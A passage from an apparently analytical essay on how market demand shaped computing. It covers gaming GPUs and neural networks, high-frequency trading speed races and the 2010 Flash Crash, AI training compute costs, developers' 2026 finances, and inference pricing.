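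The games market also made the chips programmable. From 2001, Nvidia let game studios write small programs for effects such as shadows and reflections. Researchers saw that they could use the same feature for other calculations, at first by encoding their numbers as images. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, which let programmers write general calculations for its chips directly. Part of the process was now deliberate, because Nvidia was looking for customers outside games, though it was thinking more of scientific computing in general than of AI.

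Neural networks need enormous numbers of multiplications and additions on tables of numbers, most of which can run at the same time. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes researchers already running them on GPUs in 2004 and 2006. The breakthrough came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered the ImageNet contest, in which programs identify what photographs show. They trained their network for five to six days on two GTX 580s, which were consumer graphics cards. The right answer was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

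Also in 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 cores of ordinary processors to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team used GPUs to do the same task with far less hardware. Hooker counts two ordinary cores and four GPUs in their system, though the team reported using three machines for a network of that size.

Millions of people had paid for GPUs to play games, and capability rose by a measure that is independent of the amount of hardware. The rise also depended on researchers who believed in neural networks when many of their colleagues did not, and who used the same chips to improve image recognition. But several groups had the idea within a few years of each other, which suggests that somebody was likely to try it once such chips were cheap and programmable.

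### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, coined the term "hardware lottery" for when a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks are her main example of an idea that lost for decades. Researchers had invented the standard method of training them by the 1960s and reinvented it twice. By 1989 they had combined it with the kind of network that later won at ImageNet. But ordinary processors fetch data from memory through a single narrow channel, which was too slow for networks with many layers. Most AI researchers instead worked on systems of logical rules, which suited the machines and programming languages of the day.

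In the late 1980s and 1990s, several groups made chips specifically for neural networks. Hooker blames their failure on the cost of custom chips and the lack of a consumer market to cover it. This is good evidence that markets can produce the means for AI without anyone intending it, since people who wanted better games paid to develop hardware that the people who wanted it for AI could not afford to develop.

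It is harder to say how much the hardware mattered, and Hooker concedes that nobody can easily know how an idea would have fared on other machines. Neural networks also needed large sets of labelled data, and ImageNet, with its millions of labelled photographs, dates only from 2009. Google's cat experiment also showed that ordinary processors could train a large network if someone paid for enough of them. Without GPUs, neural networks would probably have succeeded later, and first at a rich company instead of a university.

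### Chips designed for AI

The industry no longer depends on this kind of luck. Google began using its own AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), in 2015. The first version had 65,536 units for multiplying and adding, and its clock ran at 0.7 GHz, a quarter as fast as the 2.8 GHz Pentium 4. Nvidia has built special circuits for neural networks into its data centre chips since 2017. AI developers now pay for such chips directly, and they spend more than the games market ever did. The growth of AI hardware since then is therefore poor evidence for what markets do by accident, though rivalry between developers may still push them to buy more than any of them would have bought without competitors.

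Hooker worries that specialisation makes the next lottery harder to escape. A new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop. It pays off only if its use lasts more than three years, so makers design for the models that already sell. She cites researchers who tried to train "capsule networks", an unusual design for recognising images that ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and TPUs.

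*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. Chips that suit transformers could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage at once instead of writing it token by token, even if text diffusion would be better in the long run. Competition could then drive spending on faster transformers and more copies of them while a more capable kind of system goes undeveloped.

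Researchers can have some influence on which chips get made. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), a paper on the history of language research, recommends that they write algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, which would give manufacturers a reason to build them. This is easier for a large developer that designs its own chips than for a university group, which mostly has to use chips that exist because other customers buy them, as the Toronto team did in 2012.

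## The race for speed in financial trading

Financial traders paid for serial speed, unlike video game players, who paid for parallel chips. In high-frequency trading, programs buy and sell shares and other assets within fractions of a second, and no person approves the individual trades. As recently as the 1990s, people on trading floors and at desks handled most transactions. By 2019, high-frequency trading made up about half of all trading on many of the world's most important markets, according to *Just how fast?* by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (2019). Once programs had replaced people, each firm needed its programs to be faster than its rivals'.

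### Why being first is worth so much

Suppose a firm offers to sell an oil company's shares at $10.00, and news then raises their value to $10.05. Anyone who buys at the old price gains five cents a share, and the firm wants to cancel its offer before that happens. Everybody has seen the same news, so the outcome depends on whose message reaches the exchange first. The exchange processes messages about a share one at a time, in order of arrival, so the first buyer takes the whole gain even if the next message arrives a millionth of a second later. Economists call this kind of trading on outdated prices latency arbitrage.

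In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) argue that the exchanges' own rules reward being fastest. Even if every firm saw the news at the same instant and reacted with identical equipment, the exchange would still have to process one message first. As with the two translation firms, a trader who pays for a faster connection gains only until its rival buys one too. Both would be better off agreeing to stay slow, but each would have a reason to break the agreement.

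More firms join as long as there is money in it. If N equally fast firms compete for a yearly prize Z, each can expect to win Z/N. If keeping up costs each of them c a year, new firms enter until

Z/N = c, or N × c = Z.

If the prize is $60 million and competing costs each firm $10 million, six firms take part, spend the entire prize on speed, and only break even. The money comes from the firms that posted the outdated offers. Those firms cover their losses by widening the gap between the prices at which they buy and sell, so ordinary investors pay for the race.

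### Linked prices in Chicago and New York

Budish and colleagues tested this reasoning on two assets that track the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. The E-mini is a futures contract traded in Chicago, and SPY is a fund traded on exchanges around New York. Their prices move almost perfectly together over long intervals, but within a single millisecond the correlation between their movements was only 0.008, where 1 would be a perfect match. Light takes nearly four milliseconds to travel between the two cities, so the prices can't match at that scale, and whoever first gets news of a price change from one city to the other can profit from the difference.

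The median arbitrage opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 milliseconds in 2011. The median profit hardly changed, at about 0.08 index points per unit traded, or $4 on one futures contract. Firms were collecting about the same amount in a fourteenth of the time, whereas the profit on each opportunity should have shrunk if competition had been eliminating them. The number of opportunities rose and fell with market volatility. This one trade was worth an estimated $75 million a year.

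Investors were willing to build new infrastructure for prizes like this. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) gives the example of a private $300 million project from 2010, in which Spread Networks laid a fibre-optic cable between Chicago and the New York area along an unusually straight route. The cable cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13, at a cost of $100 million per millisecond saved. But light in fibre travels at only about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, as MacKenzie (2014) explains in *Be grateful for drizzle*, while microwaves travel through air at almost full speed. Within a few years, chains of microwave towers had cut the round trip to about 8.5 milliseconds, and traders who needed to be first could no longer rely on the cable. Light takes just under 8 milliseconds to travel in a straight line between the two cities and back, so hardly any time remained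 to be saved on that route.

### How often firms race

Records of completed trades show who won a race but not who lost. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, identified the losers from the London Stock Exchange's message data, which include every failed attempt to buy, sell or cancel. Their data cover 43 trading days in 2015 and about 2.2 billion messages. They counted a race when several participants tried, at almost the same moment, to trade at the same price or cancel an offer at that price, and some failed.

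The exchange had an average of 537 races a day for each of the hundred largest companies, or about one a minute. Most commonly, the winner beat the next message by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). These races accounted for 22% of trading volume. They were worth about £2 each on average, and a fifth of them had lost money one second later. Six firms accounted for 82% of race wins and most race losses.

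Aquilina and colleagues calculate that the races add about 0.53 basis points to the cost of other trading, or £53 on a trade of a million pounds. Investors paid just over three basis points in total to trade immediately, so eliminating the races would cut that cost by about 17%. If races were similar in share markets worldwide, the winners would make about $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. This global estimate is extrapolated from nine weeks of trading on one exchange, so it's much less certain than the count of races in London.

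Defenders of high-frequency trading say it makes markets more efficient and more liquid, meaning investors can trade quickly without moving the price much. Aquilina and colleagues agree that the change from human to electronic trading made it cheaper to trade. But most of that improvement seems to date from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, when programs were replacing people. The later race from milliseconds to microseconds is harder to defend on these grounds. In London, the top six firms provided 42% of the offers that others took in races but did 80% of the taking, so on balance they were using up other traders' offers.

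Some businesses had reason to want the race. Exchanges sell fast data feeds and space for traders' computers next to their own, so they earn money from firms that need to be first. The trading firms that usually win have reason to keep the present rules. The case therefore supports only the claim that each firm's spending on speed forced the others to spend, whether or not anyone wanted the total to rise.

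### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what happened. Investors were already nervous about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. When the company had made a sale of similar size before, partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time the program's only rule was to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, and it finished in 20 minutes.

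High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts at first. But they rarely hold more than three or four thousand at once, and they soon began to sell. With too few other buyers, they traded contracts back and forth among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. The selling program responded to the extra volume by selling faster. If high-frequency traders double the volume by trading with each other, a program that sells 9% of volume doubles its sales, even though there are no new buyers.

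Between 2:32 and 2:45, long-term investors sold about 30,000 more contracts than they bought. Other traders bought futures in Chicago and sold the equivalent shares in New York, which spread the fall to the stock market. By 2:45:28, offers to buy E-minis had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. The Chicago exchange's computers then halted trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover.

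A second crisis occurred in individual shares. Many firms' trading systems had paused automatically because of the fall, and their staff had to work out whether the prices were real. Some firms switched to trading by hand, but volume had risen nearly tenfold and they could follow only a few shares. Others stopped trading. Orders to buy or sell at any price were then matched with offers that nobody had expected to be used, and some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

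The CFTC and SEC concluded that a large automated sale can cause extreme price movements in a stressed market, especially if the program ignores the price. Bart Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* that the crash had no single culprit. *The Flash Crash*, a study of individual trading accounts by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, supports him. It found that high-frequency traders followed the same pattern during the crash as on the three days before it. A 2014 version of the paper says that these traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants.

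The program that started the crash followed a crude rule and was not fast by market standards. Machine speed made the rule more dangerous, because other programs reacted to its sales within seconds and people could not keep up once their own systems had stopped. An economy of many automated firms responding to each other could have similar problems long before any of the programs is very intelligent.

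### Fast programs and clever programs

High-frequency trading clearly meets the demand premise and the part of the hardware premise that concerns speed. In 2011, MacKenzie's contacts told him that the fastest systems responded to a signal in five microseconds. According to PERC's review of his book, *Trading at the Speed of Light*, one of his 337 interviewees had heard of a firm that could respond in 42 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) by 2019. If that is right, reaction times fell by a factor of about 120 in eight years, while clock rates hardly rose.

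The firms achieved this partly by having their programs do less. A processor running at 3 GHz completes only 126 steps in 42 nanoseconds, too few for much analysis. MacKenzie writes in Berfrois that the signals behind trading decisions are often surprisingly simple and known throughout the business. To save time, firms moved their programs from ordinary processors to field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits engineers configure for a particular task. These chips are very fast but inflexible, so complicated strategies are harder to run on them.

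There can therefore be a trade-off between speed and intelligence. *The anatomy of a high frequency trader*, an unsigned industry description, explains that extra intelligence in an algorithm adds delay, but that in market-making (continually offering to buy and sell), better risk management can partly make up for slower reactions. Market makers therefore have some reason to use more intelligent algorithms, whereas in a pure race to trade at an outdated price, an algorithm that arrives second earns nothing, however intelligent it is.

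The race also did not reward parallel copies as Hanson's economy would. Only one order can win the prize, so a second program that reacts at the same speed adds nothing. The London exchange is a small exception, because messages enter through several gateways whose processing times vary slightly at random. In about 4% of races, the first message to arrive lost for this reason. A firm could improve its chances by sending the same order through several gateways from different accounts, but Aquilina and colleagues found no sign that any firm did. They suspect that the exchange would easily notice.

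In *Too Fast Too Furious*, Cartlidge, Szostek and colleagues found that faster software agents can make a market less efficient. Their experiments had people trade alongside the agents.

Competition made trading much faster and favoured simple programs, which counts against the capability premise, at least where the order of arrival decides who gets paid. This may not hold in markets where customers compare the quality of what they receive. A translation firm can still sell a better translation that arrives a minute late, and AI developers racing to release new models can still sell a better model that comes out after a rival's.

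### Batch auctions and speed bumps

Budish and colleagues propose replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, held perhaps every tenth of a second. The exchange would collect the orders that arrive during each interval, find the price at which supply meets demand, and carry out every trade at that price.

This reduces the value of speed in two ways. First, a small lead rarely matters. If one firm is 10 microseconds faster than its rival and an auction takes place every 100 milliseconds, the lead matters only when news breaks so late in the interval that the faster firm can get an order in and the slower one can't. This would happen about one time in 10,000. Second, the rest of the time, both firms bid in the same auction and have to compete on price. If both know that oil shares offered at $10.00 are now worth $10.05, they bid against each other until the price is close to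 $10.05. The firm that made the outdated offer then receives nearly the full value of its shares.

The expected 17% saving in London was calculated from the size of the prize, and nobody has measured it in a market with batch auctions. In a letter to the CFTC, Budish and colleagues also argued that markets with batching should be less vulnerable to small flash crashes, because more offers would be available at any moment. The Flash Crash gives this argument a little support, because the five-second halt in Chicago was in effect one long batch auction. Traders could submit and cancel orders but could not trade, and an auction then set the price at which trading resumed. The fall in prices stopped at that point, but this was a single event, and the halt also gave buyers time to return.

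Some exchanges have tried a smaller change, the speed bump, which delays orders by a fraction of a second. A symmetric bump delays everyone equally, so the firm that would have come first still does. An asymmetric bump delays only those who want to take an existing offer, which gives the firm that made the offer time to cancel it.

The effect of speed bumps on real markets is difficult to measure, partly because exchanges design them to attract business and not to end the race. *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* therefore used a laboratory market, in which participants could pay for faster equipment before each round of trading. In this 2019 experiment, asymmetric bumps reduced spending on speed by only 20%, and symmetric bumps had little effect. Asymmetric bumps of random length, like those at two North American exchanges, could make traders spend more on speed, according to the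 paper's analysis.

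## Spending on computing power to train models

Unlike high-frequency traders, AI developers can win customers with a better product even if it arrives later than a competitor's. A developer can usually improve its next model by spending more on training, so competition can directly make models more capable.

A developer uses revenue or investors' money to rent or buy chips, and trains a stronger model on them. The developer then earns more revenue from that model, or uses it to persuade investors to fund the next round before the model has earned anything. Todd calls this cycle a flywheel in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* It can stall if the extra chips improve the model too little, or if rivals match the new model and force its price down before it has earned back its cost. Training also competes with inference for chips, so a developer short of them has to decide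 how many to divert from serving paying customers to building the next model.

### What more training compute buys

The number of calculations in a training run is approximately

C = 6ND

where N is the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many calculations again, which brings the total to six.

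Researchers measure the result by the model's loss, which is lower the better the model predicts the next token. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that the loss falls along a smooth curve as models, data and compute grow. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, fitted a formula to this curve in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

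L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

No model can get its loss below E, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss from having too small a model, and the third is the loss from having too little data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

The table starts with their own model, Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. Each of the next two rows multiplies both numbers by ten. The costs are based on a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second and rents for $2 an hour, about the price Todd gives for Nvidia's H100. The last column shows the probability that the model typically gives to the correct next token, which is e^(−L), where L is the loss.

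| Parameters | Tokens | Calculations | Chip rental | Loss | Loss above the floor | Probability of correct token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | $0.8 million | 1.94 | 0.25 | 14.4% |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10^25 | $82 million | 1.81 | 0.12 | 16.3% |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 5.9 × 10^27 | $8.2 billion | 1.75 | 0.06 | 17.3% |

Each step costs a hundred times as much as the one before and roughly halves the part of the loss that training can remove. The first step costs about $81 million extra and the second more than $8 billion.

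A buyer might still pay for the second step, because small gains in accuracy can make a large difference to a long task. On a task of twenty steps, raising the success rate per step from 95% to 99% raises the share of error-free attempts from 36% to 82%. The formula does not predict which abilities will improve as the loss falls, and it covers only the stage of training in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train their models further by rewarding them for solving problems, and that stage has its own costs and returns.

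Better software lowers the price of each step. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) uses an estimate that recent improvements in AI software have had the same effect as doubling compute every six months.

### How fast the runs and the budgets grew

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At 4.5 times a year, a hundredfold increase takes about three years. If better software also makes compute four times as effective each year, a hundredfold increase in effective compute takes about 19 months.

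Leading developers now publish little about the size of their training runs, so outsiders have to infer it. Todd noted that Anthropic's Mythos model cost about five times more than earlier ones, which suggests it is about five times larger. He thought an unusually large training run was one of the two most likely explanations for Mythos's strong results, and that Anthropic could not keep increasing compute at that rate.

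According to Todd, the price of compute has historically fallen by about 30% a year, so spending has to roughly triple each year to buy 4.5 times as much compute as the year before. Developers' revenue has grown at least that fast. Todd estimates that the combined revenue of the leading developers, excluding Google's Gemini models, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annualised 8 times in the first months of 2026.

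The most reliable figures come from Anthropic, which had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge* (2026), the company's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, and reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. OpenAI has not published comparable accounts, and its figures come from press reports, several of which cite unnamed people.

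| | Anthropic (company figures) | OpenAI (press reports) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $4.6 billion | $13 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | about $10 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion or $13.5 billion |
| Latest annualised revenue | $81 billion (31 October) | about $50 billion (end of November) |

Anthropic's later figures are from The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026). *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) gives OpenAI's 2025 revenue, citing the Financial Times. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) gives the lower of the two losses, based on reports about a presentation to investors. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) gives the higher loss and the annualised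 revenue, drawing on the Wall Street Journal. In September, Axios had put annualised revenue near $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. Quarterly revenue of $10 billion is only $40 billion a year, which makes $50 billion more plausible.

The two companies also count revenue differently. *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT, explains that Anthropic includes sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. The table therefore overstates Anthropic's lead somewhat.

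Much of the money for data centres comes from four older companies, Amazon, Google's owner Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. After the first quarter of 2026, their planned capital spending for the year was $725 billion, 77% more than the $410 billion of 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that by late October the companies' own guidance added up to $720–740 billion. They had spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

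Besides training, these totals cover the chips that run finished models for customers, as well as buildings and equipment unrelated to AI. They still limit how long training runs can keep growing at the old rate. If capital spending rises by 84% a year and the price of compute falls by 30% a year, each dollar buys 43% more compute, and the amount of new compute grows about 2.6 times a year. A training run that grows 4.5 times a year takes up a larger share of the total every year, which cannot continue indefinitely.

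### RAND's model of two competing economies

Tobias Sytsma of RAND, an American research organisation, modelled what happens when this cycle runs in two rival economies and one has a head start. He assumes that AI can already do any work a person can. His model tracks the leader's advantage over the follower, on a logarithmic scale, in the quality of its technology (x), in how widely it deploys AI (z) and in its hardware (h). Once the head start is over, the gaps change at these rates:

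x′ = λₓ·x + β·min(z, h)

z′ = ρ·x + λ_z·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)

h′ = μ·y + λ_h·h

Each λ describes how a gap changes by itself. It is usually negative, because the follower copies ideas and builds factories of its own. The other terms connect the gaps. The leader learns how to improve AI by deploying it widely (β), and better technology is easier to deploy (ρ). Higher income pays for more hardware (μ), where y is the gap in income. If the leader tries to deploy more AI than its hardware can run, the shortage limits deployment (τ).

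Whether a lead fades or grows depends on the strength of these links. When hardware is scarce and investment responds quickly, Sytsma finds that the gap keeps widening if

βμ > λₓ(λ_h + μ)

The left side is the strength of the loop from income to hardware to better technology, and the right side is the tendency of leads to fade. In one of his examples, both λ values are −0.15, β is 0.2 and μ is 0.05. The left side is then 0.010 and the right side 0.015, so the follower eventually catches up. In another, both λ values are −0.2, β is 0.9 and μ is 0.1. The left side is then 0.09 and the right side 0.02, so the lead grows, even though the follower copies technology faster than in the first example. A shortage of hardware can therefore protect the leader if only the leader can afford to end the shortage.

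Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with parameters drawn at random from wide ranges. The economies converged in about a fifth of the runs, while the leader's income reached at least a hundred times the follower's within 20 years in about half. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the economies converged. When capital adjusted quickly, a hundredfold gap emerged in 46% of runs with a three-month head start and 62% of runs with a two-year head start.

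These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities of real events. He let λₓ vary between −0.30 and 0.50, so in more than 60% of draws a lead in technology reinforced itself, as it might if AI improved AI software. He also let β and ρ vary between 0 and 1, and he acknowledges that neither has any empirical precedent.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive λₓ, meaning that technology improved itself. Given how often he drew positive and negative values, the gap appeared in nearly 80% of the runs with this feedback, but in only about 5% of those without it. In almost all of the other 82 runs that reached the gap, the leader had reinvested its income in hardware. Reinvesting revenue in chips can thus produce dominance in this model without the software feedback loop, but it rarely does so within 20 years.

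The model also covers only the gap between rivals, not how capable either becomes. If the gap grows very large, competition may no longer push the leader to spend, because a follower with a hundredth of the leader's income poses little threat.

### Competition or ambition

The leading laboratories wanted general AI before there was a market for it. When OpenAI started as a non-profit in 2015, *Introducing OpenAI* said that the organization did not need to make a financial return and that its backers had committed $1 billion. They gave much less. OpenAI later put its donations at under $45 million from Elon Musk and over $90 million from others, which is not far from the 100 million pounds that Good thought might be the most anyone would risk. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, announced its first large investment under the title *Anthropic raises $124 million to build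 more reliable, general AI systems*. Its investors were prepared to wait for a return, since its operating loss in 2023 was 13 times its revenue.

The advocacy essay *Keep the Future Human* says that curiosity was the main reason for AI research until about five years before the essay appeared. Large companies then took over and sought profit, which the essay argues would come mainly from replacing workers. A business that would not pay thousands of dollars a year for a productivity tool might pay that much for a system that does an employee's job. The essay opposes the race to general AI and infers some of these motives from what companies do not say, so it is weaker evidence than the companies' own accounts. Still, it explains why even a firm without rivals might spend heavily, since labour is a large part of the costs of a world economy worth about $100 trillion.

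High spending therefore does not prove competitive pressure, but spending on AI that hurts a firm's existing business is better evidence of it. The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) reports that Google added AI answers to its search engine to stay relevant as chatbots became popular, and that this has made search less profitable. A search company without rivals would have had little reason to do this. Investors also add to the pressure. The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026) reports that they worry both about companies spending too much and about companies falling behind rivals by spending too little. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has warned that the race could encourage excessive risk-taking, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble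 Fears* (2026).

One can argue that markets would have produced this spending even if nobody had set out to build general AI. The games market had already paid for the chips' development. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer design and tested it mainly on translation, which Google already offered as a product. Firms that sold translation, search or programming tools had reason to try larger models, and each success would have shown the others that larger models were worth building. OpenAI's donors also gave very little compared with what companies spent later. In the third quarter of 2026, the four large companies spent about $2.3 billion a day, which is as much as the donors' total every hour and a half.

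The argument that competition alone does not explain this spending rests on how profit-seeking firms behaved before OpenAI released its chatbot, ChatGPT, in November 2022. Google announced a chatbot called LaMDA in 2021 but kept it from general release, and opened a competing service to the public only in 2023. It had the researchers, the chips and the money, and a search business to protect. The people who paid for large training runs while it was still unclear whether anyone would buy the results mostly believed in general AI. Without them, established firms might have improved their products slowly for years.

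The timing suggests that ambition explains why the spending started and competition explains much of its later size. The four companies' capital spending was about $250 billion in 2024 and had nearly tripled by 2026. They had all used AI for years, but they increased their spending this much only after a rival showed that people would pay for a chatbot. It is unknown when the spending would have started without the laboratories. If established firms had begun later, they would have started with cheaper chips and might have caught up quickly.

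Competition can also reduce spending on training. Todd mentions fierce price competition from open-source models, which anyone can download and run. If a free model soon matches an expensive one, the expensive model's developer has little time to recover its costs. A monopolist could charge higher prices for longer, although it would have less reason to hurry.

### Returns on the spending

The cycle continues only if stronger models earn enough to pay for the next ones, and the two leading developers differ greatly in this respect. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and earned $13 billion. Its revenue grew by half between the second and third quarters of 2026, then hardly at all in the next two months. According to Landymore, people at the company blamed the slowdown on the weak reception of its newest model, GPT-6.2. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) relays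 a report, based on unnamed sources, that the company would use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. OpenAI reportedly expects its revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027.

Tully (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic earned 67 cents for every dollar it spent on computing infrastructure in the last quarter of 2025, and about two dollars by the second quarter of 2026. The ratio fell in the third quarter, when the company returned to an operating loss.

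In the spring, Todd asked whether Anthropic's revenue would keep growing tenfold a year after it overtook OpenAI's, or slow to OpenAI's three- to fourfold. It grew 47% in the third quarter, or about 4.7-fold at an annual rate. One quarter isn't enough to tell, but this looks closer to the slower rate. Revenue growing that fast could still cover training budgets that triple each year, as long as the cost of serving customers doesn't use up the extra revenue.

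The companies that build the data centres are under more financial strain. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, relaying the Financial Times, reports that Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together had $36.4 billion left after capital spending in the third quarter of 2025, but were short by $45.2 billion a year later. Their cloud businesses grew quickly over the same period. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled, which shows that customers are buying much of the new capacity. But some of those customers are AI developers spending investors' money, so cloud revenue alone does not show that AI's users will eventually cover its cost.

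### Power, memory chips and finance

More money does not immediately buy more compute. Sytsma gives construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre. Until new ones open, a firm that outbids its rivals mostly takes chips away from them. Todd reports that chip rental prices rose by about 30% over four months in early 2026, after years of decline, which looks like an early sign of this. If rental prices don't fall again, each step in the scaling table will cost more than calculated.

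Memory is one of the worst bottlenecks in the supply chain. An AI chip needs fast memory right next to it to keep its arithmetic units busy, so a new chip design doesn't help a developer much without it. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of this memory. A lack of electricity can also delay the opening of a finished data centre. Alphabet and its competitors still face shortages of advanced chips and of power for data centres, and Microsoft cut its spending plan for 2026 by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers had delivered capacity late. These shortages have slowed the build-out but not stopped it. In October all four companies' spending plans for 2026 were still higher than in January, according to Fitzgerald, whose January figure for Microsoft is an estimate.

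Growth in spending on computing power could stop abruptly if revenue disappoints and lenders become unwilling to fund it. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) cites a Bank of America estimate that the large data-centre companies could spend up to $1.16 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their operations bring in. Five large technology companies had already sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026.

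Investors have so far been more willing to fund some AI companies than others. In November, Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for a total of about $93.5 billion (Anthropic 2026). OpenAI, meanwhile, was reportedly struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round.

Long contracts keep spending from falling quickly if demand weakens. Anthropic has committed nearly $900 billion to computing over the coming years. Tully counts seven contracts worth $630 billion, of which 70% by value are non-cancellable, so the company would owe about $441 billion even if it had no use for the capacity. If its revenue stopped growing, it would still have the chips and would probably look for other uses for them, including more training. But Anthropic warns in its filing that some of its suppliers rely on outside lenders and may deliver late, charge more or deliver nothing if those lenders withdraw.

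## The price of a faster answer

Developers recover what they spend on chips and training by running their models for customers, and some now charge extra to run the same model faster. The extra charge is for serial speed, which high-frequency traders also paid for.

### Why a model writes one token at a time

A language model predicts each token from all the tokens before it, including those it has just written, so it has to finish one before starting the next. For every token, the chip multiplies numbers by the model's parameters, or weights. On most AI chips the weights don't fit next to the arithmetic units, so the chip has to fetch them from memory each time.

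Suppose a model uses 50 billion parameters per token and stores each in one byte. The chip must read 50 gigabytes to produce each token. If its memory delivers 8 terabytes a second, this takes 6.25 milliseconds, so one user gets at most 160 tokens a second on that chip, however fast its arithmetic is. DeepSeek V4 Pro uses a similar number of parameters per token, 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion. *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed* reports that the model writes 78.1 tokens a second, about half the limit in the example, though it may run on different hardware.

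### Sharing a chip among users

Batching lets a chip serve many users with one reading of the weights, because the chip applies each weight to all their conversations before fetching the next. But at every step the chip also has to read the intermediate results it has stored for each conversation, and users can't share those.

Ege Erdil's *Inference economics of language models* (2025) models these costs in detail. The table below is a simpler calculation that continues the example above. It assumes that the chip rents for $4 an hour and that each conversation takes up one gigabyte, or about 17,000 tokens at the 60 kilobytes per token that Erdil gives for DeepSeek-V3.

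| Users sharing the chip | Data read per step | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 GB | 157 | $7.08 |
| 10 | 60 GB | 133 | $0.83 |
| 50 | 100 GB | 80 | $0.28 |
| 100 | 150 GB | 53 | $0.21 |

Cutting the number of users from 100 to 10 makes the service 2.5 times faster for each remaining user and four times as expensive per token. Cutting it from 10 to one adds only 18% to the speed and makes each token more than eight times as expensive. Every gain in speed here makes a job more expensive, whereas in Hanson's model economy a job costs the same at any speed in the cheap range.

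In *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026), Zhuang and colleagues found that handling 48 requests at once instead of 8 cut the cost of running their models by a factor of 2.6.

Long conversations make sharing less useful. Erdil gives the example of Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters and occupies 244 gigabytes. A conversation of 100,000 tokens takes up another 36 gigabytes, so with more than seven such users the chips spend more time reading conversations than weights. At $2 an hour for an Nvidia H100, reading the conversations alone costs about $6 per million tokens, and adding users does not lower this. DeepSeek-V3 stores its conversations in a compressed form that takes about a sixth of the space, but this requires more arithmetic.

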